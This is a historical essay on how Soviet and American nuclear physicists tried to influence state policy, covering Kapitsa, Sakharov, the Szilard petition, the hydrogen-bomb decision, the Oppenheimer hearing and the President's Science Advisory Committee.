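The state still spied on physicists it protected. The Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) reproduces a KGB report from December 1957 that lists years of political remarks informers had collected from Lev Landau, a leading theorist. He had called the Soviet system fascist, yet he kept his post and his seminar. He had no say in the party's policy on Hungary.

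Piotr Kapitsa's case shows how far a physicist could go in asking for authority. He sat with Kurchatov on the nine-member committee that oversaw the atomic bomb project. In late 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score, and asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. He was off the project within months and lost his institute in 1946. Stone (1994), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, counts Kapitsa as the only Soviet atomic scientist who left bomb work without severe punishment, though Kapitsa still spent seven years under house arrest. Holloway thinks other scientists could decline bomb work if they did so quietly.

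The penalty for refusing military work became lighter after Stalin died in 1953. In memoirs excerpted in Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor as party leader, recalled that Kapitsa refused to do such work. Khrushchev was upset and delayed letting Kapitsa travel abroad, but remarked that Stalin would have drawn a very different conclusion.

### The conference that never met

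In the winter of 1948–49, officials and physicists prepared a national conference that might have done to physics what had just been done to genetics. The evidence that the bomb stopped it is less clear than many accounts suggest.

Kojevnikov (1996) gives the fullest account of the preparations in *President of Stalin's Academy*, a study of Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences. Vavilov and the minister of higher education asked the party for permission to hold a meeting about physics teaching and the criticism of "idealism", a term for theories that supposedly denied the reality of matter, usually relativity and quantum mechanics. But the main quarrel was between institutions. Physicists at Moscow University resented the Academy's control of journals, money and honours, and Ichikawa describes how several of them, who later called themselves "patriotic and materialistic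 physicists", used the campaign to attack their rivals. Pechenkin finds careerists among the activists, along with scientists who believed the slogans.

The organising committee held 41 long sessions over three months. It reserved a hall for 600 people, approved nearly every speech in advance and drafted a resolution blaming Landau, Kapitsa and others for servility to the West and similar faults. Much of the campaign targeted Jewish scientists. The conference was due to open on 21 March 1949 but never took place. Kojevnikov thinks it would have changed who ran physics without banning any theory.

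According to physicists' folklore, Kurchatov saved them. The physicist Kowalski posted a translation of one version on a mailing list. In it, Beria suggests purging idealistic physics, and Kurchatov answers that the design of the atomic bomb rests on relativity and quantum mechanics. Beria tells Stalin, who cancels the meeting. The story comes from Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy, through a conversation that another physicist later included in a book. Holloway accepted a version of it in *Stalin and the Bomb*.

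Kojevnikov does not accept the story that Beria or Stalin had the physics conference cancelled. He found no document to support it and no sign that either man took part. The party's Central Committee Secretariat made the decision on 9 April, after the minister had proposed a new date of 10 May. The head of the party's propaganda department recommended a postponement because the conference was badly prepared, but he named no new date. The secretaries approved his wording among many other items, and the conference was never held. Vavilov, who had stopped signing the proposals, apparently attended the Secretariat's meeting on other business. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet intrigue. Other historians have suggested that officials worried about secrecy, that the Academy's physicists had begun to win the argument in committee, or that Vavilov traded a senior post for the cancellation.

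Kojevnikov also argues that Kurchatov was in no position to intervene because he had not yet built a bomb. This seems to me his weakest point, since the state needed Kurchatov most before the first test in August 1949. His archival point is stronger, though a private word with Beria might not have left a record. Vizgin (1999), however, draws on extensive material in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* to argue that physicists used their weapons work effectively to resist ideological pressure throughout the 1940s and 1950s. This could be true even if the Kurchatov story is false. Kojevnikov notes that the committee's critics left people on the bomb project alone, although the draft resolution blamed Landau, whose group did calculations for the project.

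Stalin's supposed remark about the physicists, "We can always shoot them later", is even less reliable. In many retellings, it is Stalin's answer to Beria when Stalin cancelled the conference. TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb* says only that he "reputedly" said it when Beria wanted to arrest some scientists. No first-hand record seems to exist, and since the remark appears in two different settings, it was probably embellished in retelling. People may repeat it because it describes the commitment problem neatly.

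### Why genetics lost

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, won control of Soviet biology in August 1948. Physics produced bombs and genetics didn't, but that difference does not fully explain why physics survived and genetics fell, because Lysenko nearly lost. That spring, geneticists were criticising him with encouragement from party officials, and Yuri Zhdanov, the head of the party's science section, joined them. Lysenko complained directly to Stalin, who took his side and personally edited his speech. Lysenko then prepared a meeting of the agricultural academy in secret, so that most of his critics were absent when it declared him the winner.

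In 1950 Stalin also intervened in linguistics, rejecting the home-grown "new doctrine on language" in favor of ordinary comparative linguistics. Linguists had no weapon to offer, so military usefulness was not the only way for a discipline to survive. Stalin's personal opinion and skill in reaching him also mattered.

Still, the bomb probably helped protect the physicists. If party philosophers had ruined nuclear physics, a failed test would have exposed the damage within seconds, whereas Lysenko could blame bad harvests on the weather or saboteurs for years. The state also gave up little by leaving physicists free to use relativity, because this freedom helped it build the bomb and gave them no say over anything else.

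### Sakharov asks for more

Andrei Sakharov did more than any other Soviet weapons scientist to turn usefulness into influence. He twice declined to work on the atomic bomb, then joined a group studying the hydrogen bomb in 1948. The next year Beria personally proposed that he move to the secret weapons laboratory. The offer was "impossible to refuse", according to sakharov.space's *Transfer to the Installation for Permanent Work*, and he moved there in 1950. After his first design was tested in 1953, he became the youngest full member of the Academy and received a Stalin Prize, a car and a country house.

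The Soviet Union tested its first megaton-range hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The designers had planned for 3 megatons but set it off at about half strength to limit fallout and other problems (Wellerstein 2014, *Sakharov's turning point*). The blast still killed a soldier and a small girl. At the banquet afterwards, Sakharov toasted to the hope that their devices would explode only over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the test, answered with a coarse joke in which an old man prays for strength and guidance and his wife tells him to pray only for strength. Advance's *On This Day* interprets the joke to mean that scientists made the weapons and the state decided where they would fall. Sakharov later wrote in his *Memoirs* that the use of the weapon "would lie entirely outside our control".

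He then tried to influence testing, where he had expert knowledge. He calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill 10,000 people, a figure that sakharov.space quotes from the *Memoirs*. He assumed that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm, and added up that harm over a huge population and many generations. His article on the subject appeared in 1958, when it suited the government's campaign against Western tests.

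Khrushchev had announced a halt to Soviet testing that March, but he decided to resume when the Americans and British kept testing. Sakharov proposed waiting a year and using the time to redesign the new devices, with more use of computers and partial experiments, so that the military could accept them untested. *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023) reprints the list of these measures. The proposal was practical and would have let the weapons programme continue, but when Kurchatov took it to Khrushchev at Yalta, Khrushchev refused, and testing resumed that autumn.

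In July 1961 Khrushchev told the weapons scientists that he would end the moratorium on nuclear testing. Sakharov passed him a note arguing against it. At dinner, by Sakharov's account, Khrushchev told everyone that scientists should leave politics to politicians, and that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. That October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, a 50-megaton device that Sakharov had helped design. His own estimate of deaths per megaton implies that the test would eventually kill about half a million people.

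The next year Sakharov tried to stop a test he considered technically pointless, and appealed as high as Khrushchev. Although he was extremely valuable to the programme, the test went ahead. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* quotes him recalling "a feeling of impotence, unbearable bitterness, shame and humiliation".

### Did the physicists gain more than this?

The best evidence that the physicists had a larger influence on policy is the treaty of August 1963, in which the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Talks on a complete ban had stalled over how to detect underground tests. Sakharov writes in his *Memoirs* that in 1962, following a suggestion from his colleague Viktor Adamsky, he urged Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, to revive the idea of leaving those tests out. Slavsky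 later told him that the leadership was interested.

An atmospheric test ban had been proposed before Sakharov recommended one, although the timing and content of his advice fit the outcome. President Eisenhower had proposed a ban in 1959, and Washington and London offered a similar treaty again in August 1962, partly on the advice of American scientists. The Cuban missile crisis that October gave Washington and Moscow a strong reason to reach an agreement. Sakharov may well have made the compromise easier to accept in Moscow by showing that a leading weapons designer thought it safe, but it's hard to believe that Khrushchev would have refused it otherwise. The treaty also restricted the weapons programme little, since designers could go on testing underground.

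Physicists had some influence on what leaders believed about nuclear war. In March 1954 Kurchatov and several colleagues warned them that a war with hydrogen bombs could end all life on earth. Holloway thinks the leaders understood this, and Khrushchev told his son that he could not sleep after his first briefing on the weapons. Making the danger clear may be the scientists' most important achievement, although Khrushchev drew his own conclusions, avoiding nuclear war but still making nuclear threats over Berlin. Kurchatov also helped reopen contact with Western scientists in 1955 and 1956, when the government wanted better relations anyway.

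The physicists won their clearest victory in an Academy election, where they had a vote. The Academy elected its members by secret ballot, and in June 1964 Sakharov spoke against the election of Nikolai Nuzhdin, an ally of Lysenko. The members rejected Nuzhdin. Khrushchev was furious, and one newspaper dismissed Sakharov as an engineer and asked what he could know about biology, but the result stood. The vote gave members authority only over who joined the Academy.

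The physicists also won little on weapons policy because, for a long time, they hardly asked. Holloway finds almost no moral objection among them before 1955. They thought that the Americans bore the responsibility for having used the bomb first, and that their own country needed a deterrent. Sakharov never renounced that view. American bomb scientists could campaign in public, while a Soviet physicist who did so risked prison. Fear may therefore explain some of the silence, though we can't tell how much, but most of the physicists did not want to make such demands anyway.

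In 1967 Sakharov asked to publish an article on missile defence, and the leadership refused. In 1968 he finally went outside official channels and let an essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom circulate privately. The *New York Times* printed it in full that July, and the government removed him from secret work. It could do without him because the hydrogen bomb had been working for over twelve years and the laboratories had other designers.

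Sakharov's honours and fame protected him for some time after his usefulness had ended. Khrushchev once called him "a moral crystal among scientists", according to the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, and the authorities hesitated to imprison a man they had named a Hero of Socialist Labour three times. He campaigned for human rights through the 1970s. In 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. Mikhail Gorbachev released him in 1986. In 1989 the Academy's scientists elected him to the new Soviet parliament, which gave him his first vote on national policy.

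## How American atomic scientists won influence in 1945 and lost it by 1954

American bomb scientists had freedoms that Sakharov lacked, but their influence rose and fell within nine years. In the summer of 1945 they failed to change how the United States used the atomic bomb. Over the next year they helped stop the army's preferred atomic energy bill, and several of them became official advisers. President Truman overruled those advisers on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. In 1954 the government revoked the security clearance of the best known adviser, J. Robert Oppenheimer.

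### Advice about the first bomb

By 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had solved most of the problems in their part of the Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the bomb. Their work included designing the reactors that make plutonium. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) explains that this progress left them time to discuss the postwar world. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists were racing to assemble the weapons, few people asked whether to continue, even after Germany surrendered in May.

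Leo Szilard, a Chicago physicist who had helped start the American atomic bomb effort in 1939, took his worries about an arms race to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". The two men wanted different things from the bomb, so Szilard's expertise did little to persuade Byrnes.

On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic matters, agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers cites historians who believe that Byrnes saw Truman later that day and that Truman then made his decision.

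Seven members of the Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, completed a report for Stimson ten days later. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. It warned that if a treaty against nuclear weapons was possible, a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the trust needed to reach it. The scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

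The report made a separate argument for readers who thought a treaty was hopeless. An arms race would start as soon as other countries knew the bomb worked, it said, so the United States should delay that moment while it built up its stockpile. But a demonstration would also reveal that the bomb worked. The report therefore supported a demonstration if a treaty seemed achievable, and continued secrecy if it did not.

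Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, sent the report to Stimson with a memo saying it had left out the lives that military use of the bomb might save by shortening the war. Byers points out that the report did discuss saving American lives, and she thinks Compton meant to weaken its effect. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, notes that Compton also urged Stimson to study the report.

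Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence made up the Scientific Panel, which advised the Interim Committee. On 16 June the panel told Stimson in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that scientists disagreed about the first use of the bomb. The panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and disclaimed any special competence in political or military problems. Officials who wanted to use the bomb now had the support of some of the country's most eminent physicists, and the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June.

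Many scientists on both sides wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. The committee recommended that Truman do so, but at the Potsdam conference in July he told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

### A petition and a poll

Szilard then tried to reach Truman with a petition. He collected 59 signatures on a version dated 3 July, but softened it to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The archive copy dated 17 July lists 70 signers including Szilard, although some accounts give 68. Many of the signers were junior staff.

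The army could easily limit the petition's reach. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge, another project site, until military authorities stopped it as a security risk. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it. Secrecy also reduced the number of possible signers, because many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb.

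General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves sent it to Stimson's office in August, where an assistant filed it. Truman never saw it, and the order to bomb Japan had gone out on 25 July. Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence against Szilard, whom he had long disliked.

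Compton also asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he received 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled. The vote probably took place on Thursday 12 July. One transcript gives the date as "Thursday, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
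|---|---|---|
| Use it in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
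| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

An official could use this poll to support either side. The first three options all eventually allowed full military use, and together won 87% of the votes. But 85% of voters did not choose the first option, the closest to what the government did. The most popular option was also ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" might mean bombing an empty stretch of coast, a naval base or a city.

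The scientists would have been harder to dismiss if they had agreed with each other, but by the time they wanted to restrain the government, it already had nearly everything it needed from them. Los Alamos tested the first bomb successfully on 16 July. If all 70 signers had walked out the next day, the two bombs dropped in August would probably still have been ready on time. A walkout in 1943 could have delayed the project badly, but most of these scientists then feared a German bomb and wanted an American one first.

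The army's delay in passing on the petition probably mattered less. The historian Barton Bernstein, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the president's circle never doubted the bomb's legitimacy and saw no need to look for alternatives. If Bernstein is right, reading a petition from 70 scientists would probably not have changed Truman's mind.

The signers had little protection afterwards. Few continued in weapons work, according to the museum, because many could not get clearance and others objected to the work. Szilard's petition is filed with two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often record when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate. The lists don't prove this, but a benign purpose seems unlikely.

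### The fight over who would control atomic energy

Hiroshima made the scientists famous, and they could now speak about the bomb in public. They also had a better chance of influencing policy. A few men meeting in secret had decided to use the bomb, but Congress would have to vote on a law to create a permanent atomic energy agency.

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill prepared by the War Department on 3 October 1945, and Truman initially supported it. It would have set up a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed military officers to fill these posts, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. May's committee held one day of hearings, but had to hold another after scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge protested.

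The scientists were still divided. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, partly because they thought delay would harm research and talks on international control. This time the critics could bypass their leaders. Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement, *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), traces how local associations at the project's sites formed a national federation that autumn. The federation had a small office in Washington and one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Its allies had far more members and included the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large federation of trade unions.

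Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, helped the scientists in Congress. He chaired a special Senate committee on atomic energy, took advice from the physicist Edward Condon, and introduced a rival bill for civilian control in December. The scientists also had help inside the administration. Truman's budget officials disliked the May–Johnson bill because it gave the president too little control over the commission, and early in 1946 Truman endorsed McMahon's approach.

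The scientists' clearest achievement was using protests to slow a bill that its sponsors had tried to rush through, which gave McMahon and the White House officials time to organise. They probably deserve less credit for civilian control, since the budget officials had their own reasons to want it. There is also little sign that a threat to stop work decided the outcome. Scientists were leaving the weapons laboratories for universities anyway, and the War Department used their departures as an argument for passing its own bill quickly.

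The final law gave the scientists less than McMahon's first draft had. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and strengthened the case for secrecy. In March, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could review the new commission's decisions. After a public outcry, the Senate limited the board to military matters. Truman signed the law on 1 August 1946.

The McMahon Act gave control of atomic energy to an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians. It also gave scientists an official channel, a General Advisory Committee of nine members appointed by the president. But the commission did not have to follow the committee's advice, and a serving military officer would head the commission's weapons division. The section of McMahon's bill on the "dissemination" of information had become, in the final act, a section on its "control". A new legal category,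 "restricted data", covered almost everything about making nuclear weapons unless the commission released it. The FBI had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who needed access to this data.

Some of the campaigners were soon disappointed. In the spring of 1948, Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had worked for the bill, wrote an angry letter to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, quotes his complaint that the commission avoided anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

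### Overruled on the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, whose members included Fermi and another leading physicist, Isidor Rabi. Only one of the first five commissioners was a scientist, so the committee's opinion had considerable influence.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. According to Time's *The Atom*, Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, sent Lilienthal a memo on 5 October recommending an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super". Teller, Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez also wanted this, as did McMahon, who had been the scientists' chief ally in Congress three years earlier.

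The commission consulted the General Advisory Committee, which met at the end of October. *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949), sent to the commission, contained the committee's recommendations on defence and an assessment of the super, with the members' opinions on what to do about it attached. The committee wanted more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the super within five years, but warned that nobody could be sure a design would work without building and testing it.

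All eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build it. Its power had no clear upper limit, so it could not be aimed only at military targets, and the six wrote that using it "would involve a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians" (Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). They believed that atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint might set an example. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, condemned the weapon even more strongly, but wanted to ask other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

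The commissioners voted three to two against going ahead. According to a memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission ordinarily decided on new weapons itself, after consulting the Defense Department. It passed this decision to Truman in November because the implications were so large. This took the decision away from the body the scientists advised directly. Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. In December the committee reviewed its advice, and no member changed position. In January the military chiefs pressed for the weapon.

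The two sides disagreed mainly about what the Soviet Union would do. According to Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, advocates thought the Soviets would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, and that the United States would become a second-class power if it did not build one too. Opponents replied that nobody else would hold back unless the United States did. York, a physicist who later ran a weapons laboratory, concluded that the country could safely have waited, because it could have caught up if the Soviets went first. The committee was probably wrong to hope that American restraint would set an example. Sakharov, who was already working on the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen such restraint as a trick or a weakness.

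On 31 January 1950 the three officials met Truman for a few minutes. Lilienthal explained his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. That day he announced that he had told the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons" (quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). In March he approved a more intensive programme.

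### What willing rivals changed

Truman could reject the committee's advice and still get a hydrogen bomb because Teller and his allies were eager to start. If every physicist who could work on it had refused, his order would have achieved little. The support of Teller's group also made the decision easier to defend, because Truman was choosing between groups of distinguished physicists instead of overruling the whole profession.

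Most of the committee's members were part-time advisers with jobs elsewhere, so they had little labour to withhold, and they did not try to obstruct the work. Fermi even spent part of 1950 at Los Alamos, where he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam made calculations suggesting that Teller's existing design would fail. The committee had been right to doubt that design. But early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a much better one, which they might not have found without the programme the committee had opposed. Oppenheimer then dropped his resistance. He later explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it.

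Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly and campaigned with Lawrence for a second weapons laboratory. The General Advisory Committee objected that it would divide a limited supply of skilled people. The air force sided with Teller, and the commission opened the laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952, with York in charge. Livermore opened too late to have influenced Truman's decision, and Los Alamos built the hydrogen device that the United States tested that November. Livermore's first tests, in 1953, produced much smaller explosions than planned. But officials now had a second source of weapons and technical opinion, so they depended less on the goodwill of Los Alamos and on the older advisers close to it.

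### The hearing of 1954

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee when his term ended in 1952, but he remained a consultant with access to secret information. Strauss became chairman of the commission in 1953. That November William Borden, former staff director of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access while they investigated.

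Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945, was now the commission's general manager. In December he sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Nearly all of them concerned Communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before and during the war. The most damaging was about a friend who had told Oppenheimer of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer had refused, but he admitted at the hearing that he had lied to security officers about the details in 1943. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

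A three-man board heard the case against Oppenheimer in April and May 1954. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the secret documents used against him. Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better "and therefore trust more".

The board agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal, then voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". On 29 June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commission upheld the decision four to one. Its majority relied on his associations and defects in his character, and said it was not judging his opinions. The only scientist on each body, Ward Evans on the board and Henry Smyth on the commission, voted for him.

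### Why he fell when others did not

By 1954 the government needed Oppenheimer much less than it had in 1943. Army security officers had objected to him in 1943 because of the same Communist associations that were held against him in 1954, but Groves overruled them because he considered Oppenheimer essential to the project. Eleven years later the bombs worked and other people could design new ones. This is good evidence that scarcity had protected him, but the clearance rules had also changed, so scarcity may not explain the whole difference. Groves told the 1954 hearing that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the standards in force that year.

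The Cold War helps explain those standards. After the Soviet bomb, the discovery that Klaus Fuchs had spied at Los Alamos, and the war in Korea, officials had more reason to fear disloyalty and less patience with advice to hold back. But fear of the Soviet Union affected every adviser, so it cannot explain why Oppenheimer lost his clearance while Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb more strongly, succeeded him as chairman of the General Advisory Committee.

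Personal enmity explains more of that difference. Oppenheimer had ridiculed Strauss at a congressional hearing in 1949. McMillan (2018) argues in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that Strauss assembled a group to bring Oppenheimer down, including Borden, Teller and the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover. She writes that Strauss also saw Oppenheimer's call for public debate on nuclear weapons as sabotage. Rabi had no such enemy and no comparable record of Communist associations.

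The clearance system that Congress had written into the McMahon Act allowed Strauss to turn this hostility into a ban. To remove Oppenheimer for his advice, Strauss would have had to defend the hydrogen bomb in public against a famous physicist. In a clearance case, he could argue about old friendships and a lie from 1943 instead. Losing his clearance also harmed Oppenheimer more than losing a post would have, because it shut him out of every secret discussion in government. Strauss could have let the consulting contract run out, but another agency might then have hired Oppenheimer.

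The effect on other advisers is harder to measure. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested, and many physicists shunned Teller for years. Some advisers presumably became more careful about what they said, though people who keep quiet rarely leave a record of it. Scientists kept advising the government. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* describes how Eisenhower brought a group of them into the White House after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Rabi was among them. Oppenheimer never regained his clearance. The US government cancelled the 1954 decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

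## Influence through advisory posts and company safety teams

The scientists whom Eisenhower brought into the White House after Sputnik had delegated influence, meaning that a leader lent them some of his power. A leader may give experts access, so that they hear about decisions early and can argue with him, resources such as staff or computing hardware, or a veto over certain decisions. Experts in these posts can change a plan without threatening to leave, often before the public knows about it.

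The leader can also take the power back. He can stop listening to an adviser without announcing it, or cut a safety team's resources at a budget meeting. A written right of veto is usually harder to withdraw.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957 by moving an older, less prominent committee into the White House. Its chairman, James Killian, the president of MIT, also became Eisenhower's full-time science adviser. Many members had worked on radar or nuclear weapons during the war, and their panels drew in several hundred other scientists. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, the committee's main job was to give the president independent advice that could counter the sometimes self-serving recommendations of government agencies.

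The debate over nuclear testing shows why a president might want a science advisory committee. The National Security Archive recounts that Eisenhower had been interested in a moratorium since 1954 but was reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission. In early 1958 a group led by the physicist Hans Bethe, with members from the commission, the Defense Department and the CIA, studied whether the United States could detect Soviet tests and what each side would lose by stopping. The group made no recommendation, but the science committee then advised Eisenhower that a halt would favour the United States. That summer Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations, and the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban.

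New data from American underground tests made a complete ban harder to agree on, because they suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about telling small explosions from earthquakes. The 1963 treaty avoided this problem by not covering underground tests.

By then Kennedy was president, with Jerome Wiesner as his science adviser. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), Wiesner recalls Kennedy asking whether fallout was coming down in the rain. When Wiesner said it was, Kennedy rocked silently in his chair for a long time. Wiesner doubted that this was news to Kennedy, since campaigners such as Women Strike for Peace were reminding him of the health hazard every day. The committee probably deserves more credit for getting Eisenhower to negotiate than for the treaty itself, which also owed a good deal to public alarm and the Cuban missile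 crisis.

### Missile defence and the use of experts' names

The committee's longest fight was over the antiballistic missile (ABM), designed to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. *Advice and Dissent* follows the dispute through four presidencies. In 1957 Eisenhower consulted the committee and then refused to deploy an Army system because the technology was inadequate. Kennedy attacked that refusal in his 1960 campaign, but after he took office his science advisers quickly persuaded him to refuse too. Lyndon Johnson turned down another proposal in 1965, apparently because the system would have cost $20 billion and the Vietnam War was already straining his budget.

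Johnson began to waver in 1967, as the military chiefs campaigned for the system and Republicans prepared to make an election issue of it. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, invited every past and present presidential science adviser and director of defence research to tell Johnson what they thought. All except John Foster, the serving director, opposed deployment, but Johnson was not impressed.

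That September McNamara announced a smaller system aimed at China. In the same speech he named seven of these scientists as opponents of a large system aimed at the Soviet Union. He did not mention that all of them except Foster had also opposed the smaller one. Primack and von Hippel conclude that the decision was political, and that McNamara obscured this by citing experts.

After losing the argument in private, some of the advisers took it to Congress and the public. In March 1968, Bethe and Richard Garwin, another physicist, published an article in *Scientific American*. Garwin later described it in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* as a public summary of their work on the committee's panels. In March 1969, Bethe, Killian and other former advisers testified to a Senate subcommittee that even Chinese missiles could easily penetrate the system, and that building it could start a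 new arms race.

Richard Nixon, who had just become president, announced a revised version called Safeguard. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told the senators that independent scientists supported it. Senator William Fulbright asked for names, and Laird sent eight. The subcommittee invited four of them to testify and three accepted, including Edward Teller. None of the three tried to rebut the technical objections. They supported Safeguard because they wanted the country to commit itself to missile defence.

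Foster cited a confidential report by a government panel as evidence that Safeguard's equipment would work. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, told Congress that the panel had never made the recommendations Foster attributed to it. When an adviser stays silent to keep access, officials can claim her support for a policy she opposes, and she cannot correct them without breaking confidence.

The Senate came within one vote of blocking Safeguard in August 1969. The advisers had helped turn a routine military request into a close contest, although many suburban residents also opposed the system because they did not want nuclear weapons near their homes.

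### The supersonic transport

Garwin also led a review of the supersonic transport, a passenger aircraft that the government was helping Boeing develop. His panel reported to Nixon in March 1969 and recommended ending government support. The White House withheld the report. When Representative Henry Reuss asked about it in 1970, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was highly critical. Primack and von Hippel think DuBridge meant to deceive Reuss.

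Garwin testified against the aircraft without publishing the confidential report, and Congress cut off its funding in March 1971. The report came out that August, after two environmental campaigners sued for it, so it could not have swayed the vote. Garwin's testimony may have, but concern about cost and noise had also been growing for years, and the physicist William Shurcliff had organised a national campaign against sonic booms.

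### Why Nixon abolished the committee

Members learned in the autumn of 1972 that Nixon was getting rid of the committee. They had met to discuss how to improve their relations with him. Guyford Stever, who then ran the National Science Foundation, arrived late and saw them leaving. Stever (2002) recalls in *In War and Peace* that the physicist Luis Alvarez told him, "We've been fired." In January 1973 Nixon also announced a plan to abolish the White House science office and move most of its work to Stever's foundation. The National Security Council took over national security questions, along with the Defense Department, whose advice the committee had often challenged.

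*Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, a history of the period, attributes the abolition to leading scientists' public disaffection. Stever agrees that dissent on missile defence and the supersonic transport was an immediate reason, but considers that explanation too simple on its own. Under Eisenhower, the scientists had been almost the only source of national security advice inside the White House. Kennedy then greatly enlarged the National Security Council staff, which took over much of that work. The scientists moved on to subjects such as pollution and energy, on which they could less often give definite answers. Johnson lost confidence in them during the Vietnam War.

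The timing supports Stever. Nixon was relying on the Defense Department for technical judgments by 1969, but he did not abolish the committee until nearly four years later. The dissent gave him a motive, but by then he also had growing rival staffs to advise him and had just won re-election by a landslide, so he lost very little by removing the scientists.

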